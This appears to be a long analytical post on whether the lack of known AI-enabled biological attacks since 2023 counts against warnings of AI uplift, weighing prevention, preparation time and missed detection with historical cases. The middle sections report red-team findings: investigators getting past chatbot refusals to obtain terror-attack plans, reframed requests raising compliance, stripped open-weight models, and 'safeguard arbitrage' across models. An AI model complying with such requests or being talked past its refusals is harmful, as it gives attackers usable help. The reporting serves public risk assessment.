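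Anthropic did not establish that anyone in the same report's biological cases meant harm. If people who wanted biological weapons were nearly as common as people who want to steal data, we would expect more evidence of them by now, at least among users whose conversations a company could inspect. The contrast supports the view that few people want to carry out biological attacks.

The absence of attacks is weaker evidence about how much AI could help the few people who would try. A hacker needs only a computer to carry out an attack, while a biological weapon takes materials and months of physical work. AI could therefore give real help with biology without causing anything like the rapid rise in attacks seen in cybercrime.

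## Test the reply that prevention explains the absence

If few people want to carry out a biological attack, and those few need years to prepare, there may have been no attacks to prevent. The prevention reply assumes that attacks would have happened without the measures the warnings prompted, and so treats the absence of attacks as a sign that the warnings worked.

Successful precautions make a danger look unreal, an effect called the preparedness paradox. Governments greatly reduced acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and in 2022 an American commentator suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about because people no longer discussed them.

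The preparedness paradox makes it hard to judge afterwards whether prevention was needed. Many people call it the "prevention paradox", especially since Covid-19, but that name belongs to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, but where most women have children young, most children with the condition have younger mothers. GovAI's model contains a similar case. Biology PhDs are the group most likely to attempt an attack, but once AI helps everyone else, they account for only about a fifth of the risk. Rose's paradox is therefore useful for deciding where to aim prevention.

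### The Year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and that banks, power stations and telephone networks would fail. The United States spent more than $100 billion preparing, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news article reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

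Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that less than 12 hours after the new year reached the US mainland, officials were facing questions about whether the predictions had been overblown. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, replied that without the repairs, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned".

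The sceptics' strongest evidence came from abroad. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, noted that many countries had spent far less time and money than the United States and also had few problems. Members of Congress had named China, Russia and Italy as likely to suffer most. Russia's defence ministry had decided to skip a certification process in which programmers check every line of code, because it lacked the time. If countries that did little fared about as well as the United States, which spent $100 billion, much of that money looks wasted.

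Koskinen answered that developing countries depended less on computers, so less could go wrong. That may explain what happened in the poorest countries, but it hardly explains Italy. Computer experts added that countries that started late had benefited from other people's repairs. Motorola, for example, used part of its $225 million budget to help Asian suppliers find faults, and paid for overtime support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body backed by the United Nations, described a joint effort across more than 170 countries, though it was reporting on its own success.

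*Y2K AFTERMATH*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, still called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It attributed the mistaken predictions partly to poor information about how much other countries relied on technology and how well they had prepared.

So the countries that spent little were not a reliable test of what happens without repairs. That doesn't prove that the United States needed to spend as much as it did. Programmers had better evidence of the danger, because they could set a test computer's clock forward, see what failed, repair the program and run the test again. That evidence didn't depend on whether the night was quiet.

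Biological attacks are harder to judge in this way. They have no fixed date, so a single night without an attack can't settle the question. And unlike a faulty program that has been fixed, a person refused by one chatbot can try another.

### What prevention does to the numbers

Let *e* be the share of attacks that prevention stops, counting only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If λ is the attack rate without prevention, the rate that remains is λ(1 − e). Seeing no attacks limits only this remaining rate. To find the limit on the unprevented rate, we have to divide by (1 − e):

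**Upper limit on the unprevented rate = 3 / (T × (1 − e))**

If nothing prevents attacks, 3.7 years without one rule out rates above about 0.8 a year. If prevention stops 90% of attacks, the limit rises to 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8 a year.

The table uses invented values of e. Its last two columns concern the claim that AI would cause one attack every two years if nobody stopped any. The reader again starts by giving the claim a 50% chance and compares it with a baseline of 0.003 attacks a year. Prevention reduces only the attacks above that baseline.

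| Share of attacks prevented | Highest unprevented rate not ruled out, per year | Belief in the claim, no preparation time | Belief if preparation takes two years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 29% | 38% |
| 90% | 8 | 45% | 47% |
| 99% | 80 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the record cannot rule out 80 would-be mass killings a year, so anyone free to choose e can defend any claim.

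But if there would have been eight attacks a year without prevention, and prevention stopped 90% of them, it must have stopped about 27 since March 2023. Even at one attack every two years, 90% prevention implies between one and two stopped attacks on average, with only a 19% chance that there were none. Many of these stopped attacks should have left some sign.

If prevention stops most attacks, the warning is also no longer a forecast of frequent successful ones. Someone who expects one attempted attack every two years, with 90% of attempts stopped, expects one successful attack every 20 years on average. That is still a reason to keep the safeguards.

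More modest claims about the risk are consistent with the absence of attacks even without prevention. A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% implies about 0.04 extra attacks over 3.7 years, so there was probably no attack to prevent.

### How to check the reply

The prevention reply becomes testable if its defenders look for three kinds of evidence:

- **Traces of blocked attempts:** refused requests, banned accounts, cancelled DNA orders or arrests, involving people who were really trying to attack.
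- **Separate measurements:** tests of how often a measure works that don't use the absence of attacks as proof.
- **Weak spots:** places or periods with little prevention. If prevention explains the absence, attacks should be more common there.

Some prevention leaves no trace. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 after arrests over an unrelated land deal. Other people may give up on an attack because they expect to get caught. But a claim that prevention has stopped dozens of attacks needs more support than the possibility that some prevention left no trace.

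### Refusals and account bans

AI companies have published evidence of refusals and bans, but little of it supports the claim that prevention explains the absence of attacks. OpenAI suspended users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, though some had already received answers. Anthropic blocked or banned several scientists without claiming that any of them meant harm. None of the published cases shows a safeguard stopping someone who was determined to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

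The most encouraging detail in Anthropic's September 2026 report is that only one case of misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. In that case, a rival was copying the model's abilities. Safeguards can also reduce uplift without stopping a user. Anthropic argues that they substantially limited the help the bird flu researcher received by forcing the researcher onto weaker models. However, Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period covered by the report ended, and few people can use Mythos. Citing the little known misuse of these models as evidence that safeguards work is therefore also an argument from absence.

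Bans seem to be weaker than refusals. The platform operator in the chikungunya case soon returned, and passed refused requests to more permissive models.

That gap between models matters more than the average refusal rate. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested models on 542 biology questions, written with the help of 15 specialists. They think models should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. They found that some models freely give high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science. A user can therefore take each question to whichever model will answer it, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage". Against such a user, safeguards are only about as strong as those on the most permissive model that is good enough for the task.

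Refusal rates are still a rough guide to e, because a refused question may have an answer in a textbook, and a full answer may be no use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. But anyone can measure refusal rates now. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker for them, so outsiders should be able to see whether the gaps are closing.

### Tests involving other kinds of attack

Researchers have also tested safeguards against requests for help with violence in general. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a test that put almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of responses, the model refused at first, then supplied the content anyway.

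The protection was also uneven. Models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives but only about a third of those involving some other weapons. Changing how a request was presented, but not its technical content, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

The researchers made each request only once, but an attacker would keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of a full refusal, five attempts would produce at least one response that wasn't a full refusal 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the 94% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a refusal rate can overstate protection against a persistent user. However, the test covered terrorism broadly rather than biology. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to help developers build safeguards, so it has some interest in finding gaps.

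The organisation has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that safeguards have not kept violent people from using AI, although they don't show that the attackers needed it. If safeguards explain why none of the cases is a biological attack, they must be much stronger against biological attacks than against other kinds of violence.

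The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried a more persistent approach. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the tests concerned bombs and two concerned power grid attacks. Safeguards reacted in every test, for example by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them each time and had an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The chatbots assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

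GAO judged the plans largely viable but acknowledged some mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one plan chose a date with no event scheduled and others included inaccurate maps. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over a web search, and GAO replied that measuring a gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. The tests are therefore good evidence that safeguards fail to block some answers, but weaker evidence that those answers gave uplift.

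Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh went further, telling an interviewer that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports.

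Four tests can't give a reliable success rate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. But the results count against a very high value of e. If safeguards stopped nine in ten testers of this kind, and the tests were independent, the chance of all four getting through would be 1 in 10,000. Even if safeguards stopped half of them, it would be only 1 in 16.

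The tests offer little support for the idea that account bans explain the absence either. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Safeguards may have improved since the spring. IBTimes UK also reports that OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and generally got more refusals, though nobody outside the company verified this. Biology probably had better protection than bombs to begin with. Anthropic has been filtering for dangerous biology since at least 2025, but says it launched better filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development only recently. Both are reasons to expect a higher e for biology than GAO's results suggest, but only a similar test on biology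 could show how much higher.

Safeguards could stop most of the people who ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and still prevent few attacks. A defender of the prevention reply could also object that safeguards don't have to stop professional investigators, and that an angry loner might give up at the first refusal. That is plausible, but someone who gives up so easily would probably not have spent months or years making the weapon. The people most likely to finish the work are also the most likely to spend 12 hours trying to get past a chatbot's refusals.

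### Open-weight models and other weak spots

In the Year 2000 debate, sceptics pointed to countries that had done little to prepare. The closest equivalent to those countries here is open-weight models, which run beyond their developers' control. Tech Against Terrorism tested two with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Free tools can remove these protections, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

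Anthropic describes another way a model's abilities can spread without its safeguards. Other developers can train their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic says it has caught seven Chinese laboratories doing so since February 2026. In the company's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the copied answers concerned biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so outside confirmation would make its claims more credible.

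Koskinen's answers have equivalents here too. Open-weight models may not be capable enough to make attacks much easier, just as the poorest countries had too few computers to suffer much. Or people who use these models may still face protections that others provide, such as DNA screening or the police.

Brent and McKelvey can't easily use the argument about capability, because their warning was based partly on the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. If they were right about that model, people have had about two years to use its help without a company monitoring them.

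The availability of unguarded models also limits how high e can be. If half of all would-be attackers use them, even perfect safeguards on every other model would stop at most half of the attacks, and the upper limit would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 a year. To reach the 90% in the table, other measures would have to stop at least 80% of the attackers who use unguarded models.

The stronger safeguards also date only from mid-2025, so they can't explain why nobody completed an attack in the two years after GPT-4's release. If the later safeguards stopped every attack and the earlier ones stopped none, the first 2.2 years without an attack would still lower belief that attacks happen at an average rate of one every two years from 50% to 25%, or to 39% if preparation takes two years on average. This argument applies only to people who think the models of 2023 and 2024 were already dangerous.

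### DNA screening and police work

Screening applies whichever model the attacker used, which is a great advantage over safeguards on chatbots. A supplier of synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Some evidence suggests this would be a real obstacle. Transformer describes a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and other models, in which none could reliably design DNA that both got past screening and worked.

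But for most of the period since GPT-4's release, US suppliers did not have to screen anyone. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. President Trump rescinded that order and issued another that would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal funding, but the deadline for the new rules passed without any being written. The requirement applied to nobody in February 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

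Compulsory screening of DNA orders can't explain the absence of attacks in the first three of the 3.7 years, whatever Congress has done since. Voluntary screening could have stopped somebody, and a supplier that turned away a suspicious customer would have a record of the order. But Steph Batalis pointed out to Transformer that a bad actor may not need to evade screening while it is voluntary. Screening also doesn't affect an attacker who never orders DNA.

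Police work leaves a clearer record, because arrests usually lead to court cases. In 2018 German authorities identified an Islamic State supporter in Cologne who was trying to make ricin. In 2025 Indian authorities arrested a doctor who had links to the group's Afghan affiliate and was carrying material suitable for making ricin. These cases show that police can catch people before they release anything.

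Foiled plots don't show that police have cancelled out an increase due to AI. The authorities were stopping ricin plots long before chatbots existed, so the baseline already includes their work. To hide a rise in attackers, they would have to be catching more people than before. A growing number of arrests for biological plots, where suspects had discussed the weapon with a chatbot, would be strong evidence that prevention explains the absence of attacks. None of the AI-related biological cases that had come to light by September 2026 involved an arrest.

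### How much prevention can explain

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives an estimate of e that doesn't depend on the absence of attacks. Its median expert expected stronger AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening to reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a cut of 68%. If the same figure applied to mass-casualty attacks, the upper limit on the unprevented rate would rise from 0.8 to about 2.5 a year. Belief in one attack every two years would fall from 50% to 36%, rather than to 14% if prevention had no effect.

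This estimate is a judgement, and it is probably too high for the years since 2023. It assumes compulsory screening and safeguards that users can't easily trick. The United States lacked compulsory screening for most of that time, and the four platforms in GAO's tests lacked such safeguards in spring 2026. Prevention may have stopped some attacks, but there is little reason to think it stopped nearly all of them.

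The less reliable prevention is, the less of the absence it explains, and the more the absence counts against claims of frequent attacks. This is a problem for anyone who cites gaps in prevention as a warning. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO investigation, said it was "a question of when — not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. She may be right, but if safeguards are as easy to get past as the tests suggest, they can't be the main reason nobody has yet used AI to carry out a biological attack. She would have to explain the absence by the shortage of attackers, the time they need or the difficulty of the work.

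Better prevention would make a future absence of attacks harder to interpret. If Congress made screening compulsory and companies closed the gaps that GAO found, fewer attacks would succeed whether or not AI had made them easier to attempt. The absence since 2023 is more informative in this respect because much of the prevention was missing or easy to avoid.

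## Allow for attempts that nobody saw

One explanation for the absence of known AI-enabled biological attacks is that people have tried, or even succeeded, without anyone recognising what happened. There is some precedent for this. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria over a district of Tokyo in 1993, and the public did not find out for almost three years.

Before an AI-enabled biological attack can enter the public record, somebody has to discover up to four separate things:

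- **The attempt:** a person is preparing an attack or has released something.
- **The outbreak:** more people are ill than usual.
- **The intent:** someone made them ill on purpose.
- **AI's part:** an AI system gave the attacker help that mattered.

Nobody is known to have fallen ill in Tokyo, so there was no outbreak to notice. People did fall ill in two American cases, but the investigations stalled at different stages.

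### The salad bars of The Dalles

In the autumn of 1984, people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, began to fall ill with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Health officials counted 751 cases. Forty-five people needed hospital treatment, and all of them survived. The outbreak was obvious because the county normally reported fewer than five cases a year, according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education.

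Explaining the outbreak was much harder. According to a case study by the CDC, the US public health agency, investigators at first expected to find a common thread because there were so many patients. But they could not find any single food that accounted for the illness. Some residents told them about suspicious behaviour by restaurant employees and by members of a religious commune. Officials considered bioterrorism but thought it unlikely. They first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, which was a reasonable guess because workers at the affected restaurants had fallen ill before most of the customers.

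The local congressman, Jim Weaver, did not believe it. In a recollection quoted by Food Safety News, he describes a restaurant where the same staff had set up two salad bars, one in the public dining room and one in a private banquet room. Dozens of people caught salmonella from the public one and nobody from the private one. If the staff had been the source, both salad bars should have made people ill. In February 1985 Weaver accused the commune in a speech to the House of Representatives, and many people dismissed him as paranoid or prejudiced. He turned out to be right, so his recollection may make the evidence look clearer than it was at the time.

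The commune belonged to the Rajneeshees, who had moved to a nearby ranch in 1981 and wanted to control the county government. About a dozen of them took part in a plan to make residents too ill to vote in the November 1984 election. Poisoning the salad bars was a rehearsal for the main attack, which they never carried out.

The attack was discovered because the group fell apart. In September 1985 its guru, Rajneesh, publicly accused his chief lieutenant and several other followers, who had just left for Europe, of a series of crimes. Police and the FBI searched the ranch that October and found salmonella in the commune's medical laboratory that matched the outbreak strain. Members of the group later confessed. Investigators had taken a year to establish that the outbreak, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history, was deliberate. In *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused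 by Intentional Contamination*, Török, Tauxe and colleagues present it as an example of how hard it is to investigate deliberate contamination.

The group's smaller attacks attracted even less attention. Two county commissioners fell ill after drinking contaminated water on a visit to the ranch in August 1984, and one of them went to hospital. Investigators later believed that the commune had carried out similar attacks in other Oregon cities, but nobody proved it.

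### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died. Ten thousand more took antibiotics because they might have been exposed.

Even this attack went unnoticed at first. The earliest recovered letters were postmarked 18 September. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* lists two people in New Jersey who fell ill on 26 and 28 September, but investigators identified no cases there until 18 October. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that investigators confirmed the attack's first case on 4 October, in Florida, and traced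 it to contaminated mail at the patient's workplace. The patient had travelled through North Carolina just before he fell ill, and *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax, Florida, 2001* (Maillard, Fischer and colleagues, 2002) describes a search there for a natural or deliberate source.

The letters soon settled that question. The FBI recovered one from the broadcaster NBC on 12 October, and three days later someone in a senator's office opened another that read "WE HAVE THIS ANTHRAX". Less than four weeks had passed since the first postmark. Investigators would probably have recognized the attack even without a note, because anthrax is rare and the strain in the letters has caused no recorded natural outbreak since scientists isolated it in Texas in 1981.

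Finding the sender took seven years. Investigators conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents and looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. In 2002 the public learned that one of them was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute. He had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic used against anthrax, but he also had a persistent infection that would explain them. The Department of Justice believed the spores came from a particular flask, and it eventually excluded Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms that held it.

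Genetic tests had led investigators to that flask by 2007. It belonged to Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the same institute. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and in February 2010 the department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

Not everyone accepts this. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent review that the FBI had requested, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, since the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique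 to the flask, but that nobody did them. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the genetic tests were generally sound, but that the FBI had no overall framework to make its contractors test in the same way.

These reviews weaken the scientific case against Ivins without clearing him. The National Research Council took no view on his guilt, and it did not review the police evidence, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the council's panel did not contradict the FBI's conclusion. The blog emptywheel's *GAO Analysis Highlights Lab Samples Excluded in Sloppy FBI Anthrax Investigation* calls that conclusion "highly suspect", partly because its author thinks Ivins is very unlikely to have made all the material on his own. But the council could reach no significant conclusion about how much skill the sender needed, so that argument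 has little support.

It hardly matters for the argument from absence who posted the letters, because counting attacks only requires knowing that they happened, and people knew about this one within weeks.

### How likely is each part to come to light?

Nobody has measured, or could directly measure, how often biological attacks go unnoticed, so the estimates below are judgements based mainly on the cases above and on Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Each column assumes that people have already discovered whatever comes before it.

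| Scale | Attempt noticed before anyone is ill | Outbreak noticed | Recognised as deliberate | AI's part found, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project abandoned before any release | Unlikely | No outbreak | Likely, if police find the materials | Fairly likely after an arrest |
| Release that makes nobody ill | Unlikely | No outbreak | Unlikely unless someone talks | Unlikely |
| A few people ill with a common disease | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
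| Hundreds ill with a common disease | Unlikely for a small group | Almost certain | Uncertain, and may take a year or more | Uncertain |
| 100 or more deaths from a rare disease or a toxin | Uncertain | Almost certain | Very likely, often within weeks | Uncertain, and may take years |
| Epidemic that spreads from person to person | Uncertain | Almost certain | Uncertain unless someone claims it | Unlikely unless police find the attacker |

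Attempts are the hardest to judge, because detection depends so much on who happens to be nearby. German authorities noticed the Islamic State supporter in Cologne after the CIA tipped them off about something he had bought online. Another buyer might not have prompted a tip. Olvera's two experts disagreed about whether colleagues usually notice someone using a laboratory at night. If colleagues usually do, few attempts inside institutions have gone unseen, but people who work at home have no colleagues to notice them.

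Whether anyone notices an attack depends almost as much on the disease as on the number of victims. Doctors see salmonella all the time, so 751 cases looked like a hygiene problem, but a few anthrax cases were enough to start investigations in several states.

### Why AI's part may stay hidden

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a personal computer leaves no record with any company. Police would have to find that computer with the conversations still on it. If the attacker used a company's chatbot, the company may have a record but no duty to show it to anyone, and OpenAI did not report the users who had asked about poisons.

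Investigators may not look for chatbot use either. If a suspect has a biology degree and a shelf of textbooks, police can explain how the suspect made the weapon without reading any chatbot conversations. The weapon itself is unlikely to show whether a chatbot helped. The council found no scientific basis for estimating how long the anthrax in the letters took to prepare, and its range ran from a few days to several months. If experts with years to study a weapon can't tell how skilled its maker was, they probably can't tell whether a chatbot made up for missing skill.

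In most cases, then, investigators would have to identify the attacker first. Identifying the sender of the anthrax letters took about seven years, and GPT-4 has been available for only 3.7 years. An equally difficult case that began after its release would still be unsolved.

Governments also keep some of what they learn secret. The Department of Justice left grand jury evidence and material from sealed court orders out of its summary. The National Research Council learned only near the end of its review that investigators had taken samples at an undisclosed overseas site, where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples contained inconsistent traces of DNA from the strain in the letters, but nobody could grow any bacteria from them. The council called for a more thorough review that would include the classified documents. This was almost a decade after the attacks,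 so a gap of a few years in the public record on AI would not be unusual.

However, secrecy about AI's role can't explain the absence of mass-casualty attacks, because hiding that role wouldn't hide the attack itself. Such secrecy matters more for smaller crimes. For example, police could solve a ricin murder without ever learning that a chatbot had supplied the instructions.

### Why AI's part may look bigger than it was

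People can just as easily count an attack as AI-enabled when it wasn't. Suppose police arrest someone who has released a toxin and find hundreds of messages to a chatbot about how to make it. The messages alone wouldn't show whether the attacker followed the chatbot's advice or would have failed without it, yet headlines would call the release an AI-enabled attack.

Such a record could easily mislead. In the Active Site trial, about as many novices completed the core tasks without AI as with it, but an investigator who read only the successful AI users' conversations might well conclude that they had succeeded because of AI.

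Some chat records would be much stronger evidence than others. If an attacker had failed repeatedly, received a specific correction from the model that was not easy to find elsewhere, and succeeded on the next attempt, it would be reasonable to conclude that AI mattered. That conclusion would not be reasonable if the attacker was a trained microbiologist who used the chatbot to tidy up notes. Innocent records can also look incriminating, as Hatfill's prescriptions did until someone considered his infection. Many people with no violent plans have asked chatbots about poisons, and some of them will become suspects in unrelated cases.

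The first attack that journalists attribute to AI will therefore need careful checking. One confirmed case would be strong evidence against the claim that AI has changed nothing, so a false attribution would greatly distort the estimate.

### The correction for missed events

Let *p* be the share of attacks that people notice and recognise as deliberate. If attacks happen at a rate of λ, the rate that the public can observe is λp. As with prevention, the absence of known attacks limits only this lower rate:

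**Upper limit on the true rate = 3 / (T × p)**

The share *p* is the fraction of attacks that people notice multiplied by the fraction of those that they recognise as deliberate. If these are 99% and 90% for mass-casualty attacks, *p* is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89. The calculation doesn't need to include the chance of discovering that AI was involved as long as the record contains no mass-casualty biological attacks of any kind.

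The table uses invented values of p and ignores preparation time and prevention. The reader again starts by giving a 50% probability to the claim of one mass-casualty attack every two years. The last column shows how many attacks, on average, would have gone unrecognised since March 2023 if the claim were true.

| Share recognised (p) | Highest true rate not ruled out, per year | Belief in the claim | Unrecognised attacks implied |
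|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 14% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 16% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 29% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 8 | 45% | 1.7 |

For attacks with many deaths, only the first two rows are realistic, and in those the correction hardly matters. If preparation also takes two years on average, a p of 90% raises belief only from 27% to 29%. Defending the claim would require supposing that about nine in ten such attacks go unrecognised, and that one or two have killed 100 or more people since 2023 without anyone realising. That is hard to believe if the attacks used a rare disease or a toxin, but a little easier if they used a common disease in a country with few laboratories, where doctors might attribute a hundred deaths to an ordinary outbreak.

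Attacks may also be recognised late. If every attack took a year to recognise, as in The Dalles, the most recent year without a known attack would provide no evidence, leaving 2.7 years of evidence. Belief in the claim would then be 21% instead of 14%. The anthrax letters suggest that the delay would be much shorter for a deadly attack.

The corrections for missed and prevented attacks multiply. If prevention stops half of all attacks and people recognise half of the rest, the observable rate is a quarter of the rate without prevention, and the upper limit rises from 0.8 to 3.2 a year. Two assumptions that sound moderate can together make the absence of observed attacks consistent with a much higher rate, so anyone who uses both should defend each separately.

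### Failed attempts

The reply is much stronger for failed attempts. In the invented example in which AI makes a hundred times as many people capable, 3.7 years without a known attempt lowers belief in that effect from 50% to 2.5% if people would see every attempt, but only to 41% if they would see one in ten.

That is the same figure as for 3.7 years without a success. Attempts are ten times as common as successes in this example, but if people notice only a tenth of them, counting attempts is no more informative than counting successes. If people notice only one in a hundred, counting attempts is much less informative, and belief stays at 49%. Attempts are worth counting only where police, suppliers or AI companies have a good chance of seeing them, so better reporting would make the absence of attempts more informative.

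But every hidden failure is also evidence that attacks are hard to carry out, even with AI. If 100 people had made full attempts with AI's help since 2023 and all had failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success at no more than about 3% per attempt. So someone who says that many people have tried in secret can argue that AI has led more people to try, but can't easily argue that it has made success likely. Nobody yet knows whether unfinished projects will fail, so they belong to the argument about preparation time.

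### Epidemics of disputed origin

An epidemic could kill a great many people and still leave doubt about whether it was an attack. A virus that spreads from person to person can kill people far from where the outbreak began, and natural epidemics are common enough that people will look for a natural explanation. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19, which appeared before ChatGPT existed, came from a laboratory accident or from animals at a market. Neither explanation involves an attack, but the dispute shows that the origin of an epidemic may remain uncertain even after millions of deaths and years of investigation.

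An attacker might also say nothing. Terrorist groups often want credit, but someone who only wants to kill people may not. If an attacker does leave a message, it can be misleading. The anthrax letters carried Islamist slogans, but the Department of Justice concluded that an American government scientist had written them.

So p could be 50% or lower for epidemics. This barely affects the more modest claims, because the absence of epidemics was never strong evidence against them. If p is 50%, confidence that annual risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5% is about half a percentage point higher than if people recognised every deliberate epidemic. A low p matters more for the claim that deliberate epidemics are frequent, but nobody can hide an epidemic, so anyone who makes that claim should be able to name one since 2023 that might have been deliberate and explain why they suspect it.

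At a still larger scale, the observation selection effect can make people underestimate how often disasters happen. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on the risk of human extinction. Suppose a kind of disaster had a 10% chance of happening in the past, and half of these disasters would have killed everyone. Of every 100 possible histories, 90 have no disaster, five have one with survivors and five have nobody left. People exist today in only 95 of these histories, and they would find a past disaster in five of them, or about 5%, although the true chance was 10%. The effect depends on the chance that nobody survives, which is practically zero for an attack that kills 100 people, so the anthropic shadow can't explain why nobody has seen one.

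## Choose an observation window

Preparation time, prevention and missed attempts all make the absence of attacks weaker evidence, but none of them makes it worthless forever. Someone who claims that AI has raised the attack rate to a certain level can work out an observation window, which is the number of further years without an attack that would count heavily against the claim. They should choose the window before they know the outcome, because afterwards it is easy to justify a longer or shorter one.

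### Setting the date

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the event, including how many people it must harm, whether accidents count and who decides whether it has happened.
2. State the rate at which the claim expects such events.
3. State the rate that a rival view expects.
4. Decide how strong the evidence has to be before the claim loses credibility.
5. Choose figures for preparation time, prevention and detection, and give a reason for each.
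6. Calculate the closing date and publish it with all of the above.

The threshold chosen in the first step can determine whether an attack counts as a mass-casualty attack. The 1984 salad bar attack in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody. It doesn't meet the threshold of 100 deaths, but it would meet a threshold of 100 casualties if illness counted. As Anterola and colleagues note, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Oregon attack put 45 people in hospital, so it would fall just short of that threshold if "seriously injured" meant hospitalized.

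Two levels of evidence are useful for the fourth step. A likelihood ratio of 1 to 20 lowers belief in a claim from 50% to about 5%, while a ratio of 1 to 3 lowers it from 50% to 25%. The weaker ratio is enough to make an undecided person doubtful, but someone who started out 90% sure would still be 75% sure. Even the stronger ratio would leave that person 31% sure.

To reach 1 to 20, the difference between the two rates multiplied by the effective exposure has to equal 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. This gives:

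**Effective exposure needed = 3.0 / (claimed rate − rival rate)**

For a ratio of 1 to 3, the numerator is 1.1 instead of 3.0. The table applies both numerators to rates discussed earlier, treating "almost none" as zero.

| Claimed rate per year | Rival rate per year | Years needed for 1 to 3 | Years needed for 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | Almost none | 11 | 30 |
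| 0.015 (survey, if models match top virologists) | 0.003 | 92 | 250 |
| 0.010 (GovAI, with AI) | 0.0015 | 130 | 350 |

Only the claim of one attack every two years has a window that most readers could expect to see end. If the six-year window opened in March 2023 and attackers needed no time to prepare, it would end in March 2029. If preparation takes two years on average, it would end in early 2031, although the evidence would reach the weaker ratio of 1 to 3 in February 2027.

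The windows in the last two rows are too long to be useful. The annual risk would have to stay the same for centuries, and biology has changed too much in the past fifty years for anyone to assume that. People who hold these more modest views can't reasonably promise to give them up after some number of years without an attack, so they should say which other evidence would change their minds, as the forecasters did when they said how they would respond to another trial with novices.

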